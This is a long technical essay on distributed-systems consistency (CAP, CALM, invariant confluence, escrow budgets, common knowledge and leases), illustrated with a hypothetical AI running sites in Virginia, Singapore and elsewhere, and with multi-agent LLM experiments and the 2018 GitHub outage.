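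The convergence requirement excludes databases whose sites all return the same constant, such as 42. The Morning Paper's *Consistency, Availability, and Convergence* (2014), a blog post on the proof, notes that older definitions allowed such sites to count as consistent.

Attiya, Ellen and Morrison (2015), in *Limitations of highly-available eventually-consistent data stores*, found a similar limit for stores built from multi-valued registers. Under certain assumptions, such a store can't satisfy any model strictly stronger than observable causal consistency, which is slightly stronger than ordinary causal consistency. The two results use different definitions, so together they locate the limit only approximately. They also don't rule out guarantees that are neither stronger nor weaker than causal consistency, and Bailis and Ghodsi mention that there are many of these.

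### Acting only while the data are recent

Under bounded staleness, a site refuses to act on data older than some maximum age. For example, Sydney might be allowed to use its copy of the soybean rule only if the copy was correct within the last ten minutes. Virginia sends a message every minute to confirm the current rule, even when nothing has changed, because otherwise Sydney couldn't tell an unchanged rule from a broken link. If the last confirmation is from 14:05, Sydney keeps answering until 14:15.

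A system that limits how out of date its values can be stays available during short partitions but not long ones. Bailis and Ghodsi explain that no system can do better, because a site cut off for an hour can't supply a value from the last ten minutes. The limit also can't be shorter than the time a message takes to arrive.

The AI could set a different age limit for each kind of data, perhaps a year for a map of the seabed and a few seconds for the position of an aircraft. Bailis and Ghodsi also mention limiting how many versions behind a replica can be, or how far a number can drift from its true value.

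Bounded staleness would help with the dam that Virginia had ordered Singapore to close at noon. If Singapore could act only on an order confirmed in the last ten minutes, it would leave the dam open when the confirmations stopped, and the people below it would be safe. But if the order was meant to hold back a flood, the same rule would let the flood through. Singapore could also still act on a cancelled order, since Virginia could cancel it one minute after confirming it.

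Data can also go out of date while an AI is thinking. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) describes an imaginary travel agency staffed by AI agents. One agent reads that a trip is on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the customer changes the date to 21 June through another agent, so the first agent books the wrong flight even though no component has failed. In tests with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated data in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions, depending on the task. Khan designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce extreme results, so those figures don't show how common the problem is in practice.

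Khan also reproduced a real case in deer-flow, an agent application from the Chinese company ByteDance, in which one update silently erased another. Checking whether the data had changed before committing an action prevented such errors and added only about 8% to the amount of text the models processed on one task, while locking the data in advance multiplied the amount of text by up to 2.3. But the check needs a working link to the current data. A planetary AI that thinks for an hour before it acts should check again at the end of the hour, and it may be unable to do so during a partition.

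### Forty-three seconds at GitHub

A short network break can require a long repair if the system has no good way to merge copies that have diverged. On 21 October 2018, engineers replacing optical equipment cut the connection between GitHub's main data centre on the US East Coast and its network hub there. The connection came back after 43 seconds, but the service was degraded for 24 hours and 11 minutes, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018).

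GitHub stored information about its users' projects in groups of databases, each with one primary server that accepted all changes. A program called Orchestrator chose the primaries and used Raft to keep its own copies in agreement. When the connection failed, Orchestrator's copies on the West Coast and in an East Coast cloud formed a quorum and moved the primaries to the West Coast, which was correct under the rules of majority voting.

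The databases themselves accepted changes without waiting for a quorum. The eastern servers had accepted several seconds of changes that never reached the west, and the western servers began taking new changes as soon as the network recovered, so each coast had data the other lacked. In one of the busiest database groups, 954 changes existed only in the east. By the time engineers settled on a plan, the west had accumulated more than half an hour of new changes.

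The engineers could no longer switch back to the east without losing the western changes. But they couldn't comfortably stay in the west, because the programs that used the databases were still on the East Coast and couldn't work properly when most of their requests had to cross the country. They chose to protect the data, even though this degraded the service. They paused some functions, restored the eastern databases from backups, which took hours, and let them catch up with the western ones. In the meantime, some users saw information that was several hours old. When normal operation resumed, more than five million notifications to other services were waiting to be sent, and about 200,000 of them had expired and were lost.

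GitHub reported that it had lost no user data, but it was still reconciling the few seconds of eastern changes by hand more than a week later. Users had repeated some of the changes. The company expected to merge others automatically and to contact users about the rest.

The incident shows that agreeing on a leader is not enough to keep data consistent. Orchestrator had used Raft to choose the leader, but the leader's data had been copied less strictly. A planetary AI could make the same mistake if it put its chain of command under majority rule and left its accounts to catch up later. It wouldn't necessarily take a day to recover from a 43-second partition, though, because much of the delay came from moving terabytes of backups and from programs built for short distances, which a better design could avoid.

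### AI agents that share files

Today's AI agents often work on copies of the same files, which gives some evidence of how well they handle divergence. Mieczkowski and colleagues ran experiments with teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Self-organizing teams failed far more tests than teams with preassigned work, and they were also slower. The median speedup, which is the time one agent needed divided by the time the team needed, was 1.36 with preassigned work and 0.88 without, so self-organizing teams were typically slower than a single agent.

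In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same first task, to write a function that formats numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Each choice was sensible, but other parts of the program would depend on which one survived. The system used locks to stop two agents from writing to a file at the same moment, but locks don't stop an agent from replacing a teammate's finished file in the next round.

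Self-organizing teams did have one advantage. A free agent could pick up work that a slow one hadn't started, so the typical wait for the slowest member was 1.42 seconds instead of 2.64. However, the published results may make these teams look better than they were, because the researchers repeated runs that timed out. Only self-organizing teams needed repeats, 91 in all.

Newer models merge more of their changes, but sometimes because their agents avoid editing the same files. In August 2026, Anthropic described swarms of 10 to 80 agents that each spent 12 hours building a fantasy game in a shared code repository, where proposed changes had to be merged into the main version. In the swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 sets of changes and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents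 merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and merged most of their work, though every swarm's game was bad.

Identical agents also tend to collide by making the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their separate lines of work.

The thousand agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem did much better. Martin and colleagues describe how each agent worked on its own branch, a private copy of the project, and then asked to merge its work into one main branch, where a grader checked the proofs. The agents could diverge, but they shared a single point of reference. For the first version of the proof, earlier in 2026, a platform called Prove2Me had supplied that reference as a tree of statements and the proofs linking them. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia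 University laboratory behind Prove2Me, reports that agents without the platform had duplicated one another's work.

Mathematics is also an unusually good subject for merging. A theorem one agent proves stays proved whatever the others do, and two agents who prove it separately waste effort but don't contradict each other. Sharing seems to help most on tasks like this, where progress accumulates and is easy to check. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, gave agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working independently. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents also compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, against a previous best of 2,461. But Park and colleagues found that independent agents could do better when computing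 power was scarce or there was no clear measure of progress.

None of these experiments cut the agents off from one another. The agents could always reach the main branch and the shared folder, so they could check for conflicts at any time. Copies in Singapore and Sydney that were disconnected for a day couldn't do that, even if they were far better at merging.

### When the merged record is correct and the actions were not

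Merging combines the sites' records, but it can't undo what the sites did while they were disconnected. Suppose the AI tracks spending from its $100 million reserve fund in a CRDT counter, with one entry for each side's spending in millions of dollars. The west holds (70,0), the east holds (0,60), and the merged state is (70,60). Every site now has the correct total of $130 million, which is $30 million more than the fund held. Likewise, the merged record can accurately show that both sides promised the salvage ship, even though there is only one ship.

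Bailis and Ghodsi state that a system that stays available in a partition can't enforce every rule about the data as a whole, such as a ban on duplicate account numbers. In some cases it can't even keep one balance from falling below zero. But it can compensate afterwards. For example, banks let cash machines that have lost contact with the branch pay out money, and charge a fee if the customer has overdrawn the account.

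They suggest that the designer maximize B − CR, where B is the benefit of carrying on, C is the cost of each error and R is the rate of errors. If working through the partition is worth $50 million to the AI and each broken promise costs $2 million to put right, carrying on pays as long as it breaks fewer than 25 promises. The calculation depends on every error having a price. Kenya might accept money and a later ship, but if Singapore has closed the dam on the people working below it, the AI has no way to compensate them.

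## Which decisions are safe without contact

Merging records can't bring back money that two sites have both spent, so a site that loses contact needs to know which of its decisions could do that kind of damage. Database researchers have developed two tests. One is whether news from another site could overturn a conclusion, and the other is whether two records that are each acceptable could combine into one that isn't. If the answer to the relevant question is yes, the decision needs either coordination, which means waiting for messages from other sites before acting, or an arrangement made before the sites lost contact.

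### Conclusions that later news cannot overturn

A program is monotonic if extra information never makes it withdraw a conclusion. Let P(S) be the set of conclusions that a program P draws from a set of inputs S. Then P is monotonic if, for all sets of inputs S and T,

if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)

where ⊆ means "is contained in".

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two routine computing jobs, only one of which is monotonic. The monotonic job is detecting a deadlock. One task may be waiting for a second to release a file while the second waits, perhaps through several others, for the first, so none of them can continue. Each machine knows about some of these waits and tells the others. Once any machine finds a closed loop, it can report a deadlock immediately, because learning of further waits can reveal more loops but can't remove this one.

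The other job is finding garbage, which is stored data that a running program can no longer reach through any chain of references. A machine with no record of a chain leading to an object may be missing a reference held on another machine. If it erases the object and such a reference exists, the program will fail. The machine therefore needs information from all the others before it declares anything to be garbage. Deadlock detection also involves searching for paths through a network of links, but it depends on finding a path rather than confirming that there is none.

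The CALM theorem (for "consistency as logical monotonicity") generalises from these examples. It states that a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Hellerstein conjectured this in 2010, and Ameloot and colleagues later proved it for database queries that run on a network of machines. "Consistent" here means that the outcome depends only on what information the machines receive, not on the order or timing of the messages. Unlike linearizability, this doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the latest value. A monotonic program can therefore stay available and consistent in this sense during a partition without contradicting the CAP theorem.

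*A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) gives a shorter proof that doesn't rely on databases. The proof has two halves when applied to the five sites.

1. **Monotonic programs need no coordination.** Each site stores every input it has received, pools its inputs with those of any site it can reach, and reports whatever follows from them. During the partition, Singapore has only a part S of the full set of inputs T. Because P(S) is contained in P(T), everything that Singapore reports will still hold when the rest arrives.
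2. **Programs that need no coordination are monotonic.** Singapore can't tell whether S is all the information there is. If it may not wait to find out, it has to report P(S). The correct answer may turn out to be P(T), and Singapore's report must not contradict it. So P(S) must be contained in P(T), whatever S and T are.

A more intelligent program can't get round this, because the condition applies to the problem itself, whatever method is used to solve it. But designers can sometimes change the problem. Hellerstein and Alvaro discuss an online shopping cart whose copies accept changes in any order. Checkout isn't monotonic, because a copy that receives a checkout order can't tell whether a late change is still on its way. The designers can have the customer's browser attach to that order a list of all the changes it has sent, so that a copy waits only for those changes. An AI could do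 the same by listing, with each of its orders, the earlier messages that the order depends on. Singapore would then know when it had everything it needed, though it might still have to wait for a link to come back.

The original theorem covers problems with one right answer for each set of inputs. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends it to decisions with several acceptable outcomes. The paper calls a decision a commitment if it permanently rules out an outcome that no remaining option includes. It identifies three common kinds of output that require a commitment: putting simultaneous events in order, choosing among rivals, and excluding information before it arrives.

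His example of shutting out information is an election with three voters and two candidates. Each candidate has one vote, and the third ballot is late. The registrar can safely announce that there is no winner yet, because any later result is compatible with that. Announcing "no winner" as the final result relies on the same two ballots, but it is a commitment because it closes the polls early.

### Rules about the whole system

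Monotonicity alone doesn't prevent an account from being overdrawn. The blog post *When Does Consistency Require Coordination?* (2014) gives the example of a shared counter that can only go down. The program is monotonic because withdrawals only accumulate, and every site will eventually agree on the balance, but that balance may be below zero.

A ban on negative balances is an invariant, a condition that the whole system must always satisfy. Bailis and colleagues propose a test for invariants called invariant confluence. Suppose that two sites start from the same valid state and lose contact, and that each then makes only changes that keep its own state valid. The operations are invariant confluent if merging the two states always gives another valid state. Bailis and colleagues prove that sites can answer every request, converge and preserve the invariant without coordination exactly when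 the operations pass this test. If the operations fail, some pair of changes will break the invariant when merged, even though each is valid on its own. Neither site can detect whether the other has made its half of the pair, so at least one has to wait.

Whether a site can act safely without contacting the others depends on both the rule and the operation. If no balance may fall below zero, deposits are safe without contact but withdrawals are not. If every employee must have a different number, two sites can't both be free to assign a specific number, such as 7, to a new employee. But each can assign any unused number from a range reserved for it. If the system must always have at least one user, deletions are unsafe because two sites might each delete a different one of the last two users.

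Bailis and colleagues applied the test to TPC-C, a standard database benchmark modelled on the business of a wholesale supplier. Ten of its twelve invariants passed. The two that failed require order numbers to run in sequence, so giving each site its own range of numbers would not work. Instead, they gave each order a temporary number and assigned the real one at the last moment on a single server. With coordination confined to that step, their system handled 12.7 million new orders a second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best. TPC-C covers only twelve invariants for one kind of business, so this result is a poor guide to what share of an AI's decisions would pass.

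### Dividing a budget in advance

Spending from the AI's reserve fund is not safe without contact. If the fund holds 100 units and each side of the partition spends 60, each side records a valid balance of 40, but together they have spent 120, more than the fund held.

Ordinary CRDTs can't enforce such a limit, as *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018) points out, but sites can enforce it by dividing the money in advance, a method known as escrow. In *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015) built escrow into a data type called the bounded counter. They divide the gap between a counter's value and its limit into rights, each of which belongs to one site. For example, a counter that stands at 40 and may not fall below 10 has 30 rights, and three sites might hold 10 each. A site can use its own rights without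 contacting the others. Its record of the rights it has spent and given away is always current, but it may not yet include rights that another site has sent, so the site can underestimate its share but never overestimate it.

If each of the AI's five sites gets 20 units and none spends more than its share, total spending can't exceed 5 × 20 = 100, whatever happens to the network. But Singapore and Sydney must stop once they have spent 40 between them, even if the other three sites have spent none of their 60.

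Sites that are still in contact can transfer rights, so Singapore can use whatever Sydney doesn't need. Adding income is also safe without contact. *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) gives the example of a health system's budget. A site can add payments to the budget at any time, but it can buy supplies on its own only until its share runs out.

Any scheme that lets sites spend without contact and never exceeds the limit has to divide the money. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that AI agents that hand work and spending power to one another can keep spending after losing contact only if each has a budget for its exclusive use. If Virginia and Singapore could both spend the last unit, neither could tell whether the other already had. So if the western sites can spend up to x without contact and the eastern sites up to y, x +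 y must be at most 100 to guarantee that the limit holds. Majority rule divides the money this way too, with nothing for the smaller side. The AI could also combine majority rule with exclusive budgets.

| Arrangement | Most the west can spend | Most the east can spend | Is the limit safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side spends what its books show | 100 | 100 | No |
| Every payment needs a majority | 100 | 0 | Yes |
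| 20 units for each site | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| 10 units for each site, and 50 that need a majority | 80 | 20 | Yes |

The shares don't have to be equal. An AI that could forecast where emergencies were likely might give Singapore more during the cyclone season, and better forecasts would leave less money idle in the wrong place. This is one way greater intelligence would reduce the harm from a partition, even though it can't increase the total amount of money.

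Lost messages can cause overspending even when the sites have divided a budget correctly. In an example from Zhu and Wang, two agents are each allowed one payment. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the program in charge treats the request as failed and makes the first agent's payment available again, so the second agent uses it. Then the original request goes through, and the agents have made three payments on a budget of two. This can happen however long the timeout is.

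Zhu and Wang keep treating the money as unavailable until there is proof that the payment went through or never will. They handle transfers similarly. If the link fails while Virginia is sending 5 units to Singapore, Virginia can't take them back just because it has received no reply, since Singapore may already have them. The limit holds, but some money may be unusable for the whole partition, or permanently if the proof never comes.

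### Sorting an AI's decisions

The classification below is an inference from these theorems, whose authors did not apply them to a planetary AI.

| Decision | Can a cut-off site make it alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record an observation | Yes | Later reports add to the record without erasing it |
| Prove a theorem | Yes | No news from elsewhere can invalidate a correct proof |
| Spend from a shared fund | Only within its own share | Two sums that are each affordable can exceed the limit together |
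| Promise the only salvage ship | Only if no other site may promise it | Two promises can each be valid and still conflict |
| Appoint one successor | Only if no other site may appoint one | Two appointments can't merge into one |
| Take an irreversible step if no site has objected | No | An objection may exist that hasn't arrived |

**Observations and proofs.** Recording an observation is safe, but drawing a conclusion from it may not be. "São Paulo reported a diseased field at 10:00" remains true even if the report was mistaken. Concluding that "there is no disease in Brazil" is like declaring an object garbage, because a single report from elsewhere can overturn it. Singapore can still treat the conclusion as probable and plan accordingly, but it shouldn't do anything that would be disastrous if the conclusion were false. Similarly, Singapore can rely on a proof of a theorem, but it can't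 safely assume that nobody else has proved it.

**Exclusive promises.** A single ship can't be divided into shares, but the AI can give one site sole authority over it. In Hellerstein's analysis, a choice with a single owner needs no coordination, because no other site can make a rival choice. If only Ireland may promise the salvage ship, Ireland can answer Kenya at once during the partition, but Singapore has to tell Indonesia to wait. If Ireland stops responding, Virginia can't safely take over the ship, because the Irish site may still be running but out of reach. Giving Ireland's authority an expiry time would help if the sites' clocks were reliable, though the ship would be unavailable until that time.

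**Successors.** Suppose the AI wants to hand control to an improved version of itself. If each side of the partition picks its own candidate, the merged record will contain two successors, each with powers meant for one. Separate revisions of the final goal would cause similar trouble. Giving one site the sole right to appoint a successor would prevent this, but an attacker who captured that site could then choose the next ruler of the planet. Since a handover can usually wait a few days, requiring a majority decision seems safer.

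A site can't safely take an irreversible step under the rule "go ahead if no site has objected", because an objection may still be on its way. Adding a deadline doesn't help, since an objection sent before the deadline may arrive after it. The AI could instead use the rule "go ahead once all five sites have approved". If no site can withdraw its approval, a site that has received all five can act without checking again. If sites can withdraw approval, the problem returns, as it did when Virginia cancelled its order to close the dam.

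Requiring five approvals also means that the AI can't take the step during a partition unless all five arrived beforehand. Li and Lee point out that designers who are willing to wait can often make a problem monotonic, for example by requiring no result until all the information is in, but that the outcome may not be useful. By contrast, if the rule is that any objection stops the step, a site that receives one can stop immediately, because no further message could make that wrong. A cut-off site can therefore always follow an instruction to hold back. This is safe where inaction is harmless, but not where the step was needed to prevent harm, such as closing a dam to stop a flood.

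### Rules that nobody wrote down

Invariant confluence protects only the invariants that designers have stated. Bailis and colleagues warn that if the list is wrong or incomplete, a system can pass the test and still behave incorrectly. They advise designers who can't be sure of their list to use a more conservative method, such as making the system behave as if it ran transactions one at a time. A wholesale supplier can probably write down most of its important rules, but an AI that governs a planet will keep meeting situations that its designers never listed.

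Suppose that the only two stores of seed for a rare wheat are in Norway and Japan. Ireland manages the Norwegian store and Singapore the Japanese one. During the partition both stores need expensive repairs, and each site lets its seeds die because the other store has the same variety. Neither site has overspent, broken a promise or interfered with the other's property, but the wheat is now extinct. The missing invariant was that at least one store must survive. Giving each site sole authority over its own store didn't prevent the loss, because the invariant concerned both stores.

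A superintelligence would presumably think of many more such rules than human designers could, and once it had thought of this one, it could enforce it with little coordination. Whittaker and Hellerstein's *Interactive Checks for Coordination Avoidance* proposes dividing the valid states of a system into segments, each with its own list of permitted operations. Sites perform those operations freely within a segment and coordinate only to move to another. In one segment, the Norwegian store would have to stay open, and Singapore could close the Japanese one without contacting any other site. In another, the roles would be reversed. In the paper's tests, this approach handled 10 to 100 times as many operations as a linearizable system when the work needed little coordination.

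The AI would also have to work out which operations were safe under its rules. Whittaker and Hellerstein note that this question is undecidable in general, so no program, including any a superintelligence could write, can answer it correctly in every case. Many ordinary cases are still easy. Their prototype, Lucy, checked several common kinds of database work in less than half a second each, although its general method sometimes needs a person's help.

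Bailis and colleagues suggest assuming that coordination may be necessary in cases that a checker doesn't recognise. That is sensible for a database, where the usual harm is a delay. A planetary AI with the same policy would stop whenever a partition coincided with something new, and a war or a natural disaster could easily cause both. If it instead assumed that unfamiliar actions were safe, it would risk more mistakes like the one with the seeds. It could choose between waiting and acting by comparing the likely harm from each, but a cut-off site would have to do this without knowing what the other side was doing.

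## Coordinating without messages: common knowledge and prior agreement

A site that has lost contact can still rely on what the sites agreed on before the link failed, and such agreements can replace many messages. But some joint actions require more certainty than messages can provide, even if the network happens to deliver every one.

### The coordinated attack problem

Two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack at the same time, they will win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan yet, and they can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured. Neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too.

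General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. General B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B received it, so A won't attack. B sends back an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, which leaves A in doubt again.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of messages is enough.

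1. If no message arrives, B has never heard of the plan, so the generals can't attack together.
2. Suppose that k delivered messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. Neither general ever attacks alone, so the other general must attack too, even if the last message went missing.
4. The last message therefore makes no difference, and k messages would have been enough after all, which is a contradiction.

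Since zero messages are not enough, neither is one, and by the same reasoning, neither is any larger number. The generals can be sure that neither will attack alone only if neither ever attacks. This holds even on a night when no messenger is lost, because the generals can't be sure that none was.

Sites in Virginia and Singapore would face the same problem if each controlled a satellite and the two satellites would collide unless they changed orbit together or not at all. The problem is hard because it requires certainty. Halpern and Moses note that the generals can make a lone attack very unlikely. If A sends six messengers, each with an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that all six are captured is one in a million, and A might reasonably attack without waiting for a reply. Virginia could likewise send its order over six routes, though a single fault or attacker might block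 them all.

### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Eφ means that everyone in the group knows the fact φ, then common knowledge of φ is

Cφ = Eφ and EEφ and EEEφ and so on

In the attack problem, each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that if two generals never attack alone, then whenever they attack, it must be common knowledge that they are attacking, so no finite number of levels is enough.

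Deeper levels can matter in practice, as the puzzle of the muddy children shows. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can prove that they themselves are muddy. Both say no. He asks again, and both say yes. Alice has worked out that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and would have said yes the first time. Both children already knew what their father told them, but until he spoke, Alice didn't know that Bob knew it. If he had told each child in private, neither could have solved the puzzle.

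Halpern and Moses also define a much weaker state called distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if its members would know it after pooling everything they know. Suppose São Paulo knows that a supplier's wheat is diseased, and Singapore knows that a ship is carrying wheat from that supplier. The AI then has distributed knowledge that a diseased cargo is at sea, although no site knows it. Saying that a planetary AI "knows" something during a partition is therefore ambiguous.

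On a network that may lose messages, communication can't create common knowledge. Halpern and Moses prove that anything that is common knowledge at a given time would have been common knowledge even if no message had arrived. The same is true if every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time. Under their definition, a site knows everything that follows from what it has observed, however hard that is to work out, so these results also apply to a superintelligence.

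Even a guaranteed maximum delay is not enough for common knowledge if the delay varies. Suppose Virginia sends Singapore an undated message that takes between 78 and 278 milliseconds, and the sites' clocks are not synchronized. After 278 milliseconds, Virginia knows that Singapore has the message. But Singapore doesn't know exactly when Virginia sent it, so it may have to wait until 478 milliseconds after the sending to be sure that Virginia knows. Each further round of "Virginia knows that Singapore knows" takes another 200 milliseconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many rounds, so the sites never reach it.

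The obstacle to common knowledge is uncertainty about the delay, not the delay itself. If the message always took exactly 278 milliseconds and both sites knew this, its contents would become common knowledge on arrival. A perfect shared clock would also solve the problem if Virginia timestamped its message. But real clocks always have some error, and even a nanosecond of uncertainty is enough to prevent common knowledge. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) conclude in *Common knowledge revisited* that, strictly speaking, no new fact can become common knowledge in any practical system.

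Nobody can know that a fact is common knowledge unless everyone else in the group knows this too. They must all come to know it at the same instant, and sites with imperfect clocks can't guarantee that. A more powerful mind would not solve the problem by working through the infinite number of levels. Fagin and colleagues reject the idea that the number of levels is the obstacle, because for machines with a finite number of possible states, common knowledge amounts to some finite number of levels and is still out of reach.

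### Weaker kinds of agreement

People and computers coordinate all the time, so they must manage without strict common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues point out that tiny differences in timing often don't affect the task. If each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and understand the father, the children don't strictly have common knowledge of what he said, but they still solve the puzzle.

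Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge that support looser coordination. A group has ε-common knowledge of a fact when, within a period of length ε, everyone comes to know both the fact and that the group has ε-common knowledge of it. Eventual common knowledge is similar but sets no time limit. If messengers always arrived within an hour, General A could send the order and attack immediately, and General B could attack on receiving it. The two attacks would be at most an hour apart.

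The table shows when two sites can guarantee a joint action that one of them proposes by message.

| How the network behaves | Both act at the same instant | Both act within a fixed time | Both act eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| It may lose messages | No | No | No |
| Every message arrives, but with no maximum delay | No | No | Yes |
| Every message arrives within a known time, but clocks are imperfect | No | Yes | Yes |
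| Every message arrives within a known time, and clocks agree perfectly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the link between two sites always comes back at some point, and each site resends its messages until it gets a reply, every message eventually arrives. During the day-long partition, Virginia could therefore be sure that Singapore would carry out an order eventually, but not that it would do so by noon.

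*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) argues that the usual definition of common knowledge requires the wrong thing, and replaces it with one based on what each party knows when a particular event happens to it. For example, a sender releases a carrier pigeon that always delivers its note in seven or eight hours. When she releases it, she knows that the recipient will know, when it arrives, that she knew what the note said when she released it, and so on without end. Under the new definition, the contents are common knowledge between the sender at the time of release and the recipient at the time of arrival.

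Their version of the generals' problem shows why the new definition is useful. Two generals want to attack at sundown if conditions are good, and each needs an hour to prepare. Around noon, one learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who always arrives but takes one to two hours. Neither general has an accurate clock, though both can recognise sundown. Under the new definition, common knowledge arises early enough for them to prepare, whereas under the traditional definition it doesn't arise before sundown. One general starts preparing when she sends the emissary and the other when the emissary arrives, so both are ready in time. Virginia and Singapore could move their satellites in the same way, by sending the order well ahead and naming a moment that both sites can recognise closely enough.

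Gonczarowski and Moses also prove a version of a theorem by the economist Robert Aumann that applies despite uncertain delays. The original theorem states that two people who start from the same assumptions can't disagree about the probability of an event if their estimates are common knowledge. Under the new version, two copies of an AI that started with the same assumptions and kept exchanging estimates of the risk of famine could reach the same figure, even over a link with irregular timing.

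This account deals with uncertain timing but not with lost messages. It requires that any message sent also arrives, in every possible history. It therefore doesn't help the generals if the enemy might capture the emissary, or a site that hasn't heard for hours whether its last order arrived.

### Rules, clocks and leases

None of these theorems limits what designers can build into every site from the start. If the generals had agreed the previous evening to attack at dawn, they would have needed no messenger. A site with a good clock always has one piece of current information about the others, the approximate time there, and sites that share a rule can use it to coordinate their actions.

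For example, Ireland and Singapore could share a satellite channel by using it in alternate minutes, with a short gap between turns to allow for clock error. They could continue without exchanging messages for as long as their clocks stayed accurate. But the sites couldn't share the salvage ship by taking turns to promise it. A promise Ireland made in its hour would still bind the ship in Singapore's hour, and Singapore wouldn't know about it.

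A lease is more flexible because it gives its holder rights for a limited time, after which they lapse unless renewed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed them for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A computer with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy without checking with the server, because the server will not let anyone change the file during that time without the computer's approval. If the computer stops responding, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change.

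Suppose Virginia keeps the rule on Brazilian soybeans, and Singapore holds a ten-minute lease on it, which it renews every minute. The link fails just after a renewal at 14:05. Singapore can keep answering "allowed" until 14:15, and its answers will be correct, because Virginia can't record a ban before then without Singapore's approval. Bounded staleness would also let Singapore answer for ten minutes, but the answers might be wrong. After 14:15, Singapore stops answering and Virginia can record a ban without Singapore's approval, so the right to act passes from one site to the other without a message. The CAP theorem still applies, since Virginia may have to wait before 14:15 and Singapore has to wait afterwards.

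A long lease lets the holder work undisturbed, but it holds up everyone else for longer if the holder disappears. Gray and Cheriton estimated that in one file system, a ten-second lease would cut the messages needed for consistency to 10% of the number without leases, and that longer leases would add little benefit. Leases also shift work from reading to writing, because a write must reach more machines when a read consults fewer (Panas, 2026, *Ditto*). If all five sites held leases on the soybean rule, any of them could read it instantly, but every change would need approval from all five, or would have to wait for the leases of any missing sites to expire.

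Sites can also lease out the position of leader. Under the majority rule described earlier, a leader has to check that a majority still recognises it before answering a question about the latest decisions. According to *Bodega* (2025), a leader that holds leases from a majority can safely conclude that it is the only leader. Virginia could then answer immediately instead of waiting at least 77 milliseconds for replies from Ireland and São Paulo.

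In older designs, a new leader can't do anything until its predecessor's lease has expired. In the database TiDB, this causes a gap of about ten seconds. *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025) describes a design that shortens this gap. The new leader accepts changes straight away and confirms them once the old lease runs out. In a test, it could also answer 99% of reads in the meantime.

### The margin for clock error

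The granter of a lease must not treat it as expired until the holder does. Gray and Cheriton explain that this rule can break if the granter's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow. Virginia may then record a ban while Singapore still treats its lease as valid. The opposite faults are harmless because they only make Singapore stop too early or Virginia wait too long.

Both sides leave a margin for timer error. Suppose a lease lasts for a time Δ, and a site's timer can gain or lose at most ε over that time. Following the approach in LeaseGuard, the holder stops after Δ − ε and everyone else waits until Δ + ε. Singapore should also start its timer when it asks for the renewal, because Virginia's timer is already running by the time the reply arrives.

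For a ten-minute lease, the margin is small. Google's worldwide database Spanner allows for clock drift of 200 microseconds per second, according to lecture slides from Princeton University. Over ten minutes, that is 0.12 seconds, so Singapore would stop after 599.88 seconds and Virginia would wait for 600.12.

Rules that refer to the time of day need a larger margin if a site can't correct its clock. At the same rate of drift, a clock could be wrong by 17 seconds after a day without correction. Most of this error is avoidable, because a partition between sites needn't cut a site off from an accurate clock. Google, for example, equips its data centres with satellite receivers and atomic clocks. Davis and colleagues report that the average clock error was below 50 microseconds on the Amazon servers they used, and that Meta keeps its clocks accurate to within one microsecond.

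Faulty software may be a bigger risk than faulty clocks. Davis and colleagues list errors in how two widely used programs, etcd and HashiCorp's version of Raft, handle leases. These errors can make the programs return stale data. Users reported the HashiCorp errors in 2016, and they were still there in late 2025. A superintelligence would presumably write better code, but an attacker might still tamper with its clocks. If someone secretly slowed Singapore's clock before cutting the link, Singapore could keep using authority that Virginia had already given to another site.

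### Sharing a goal without sharing information

Suppose the AI's sites in Ireland and Singapore each have to choose a type of ship fuel, A or B, for the ports they run. If they choose the same type, ships can refuel at both ends and the AI gains 10. Each site also receives a signal, which is local evidence about which fuel is cheaper there. The AI gains another 3 for each site whose choice matches its signal. The signals are independent, and each is equally likely to favour A or B. Both sites want to maximise the AI's total gain.

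| Rule | Average gain from matching each other | Average gain from matching signals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each site follows its own signal | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Both sites always choose A | 10 | 3 | 13 |
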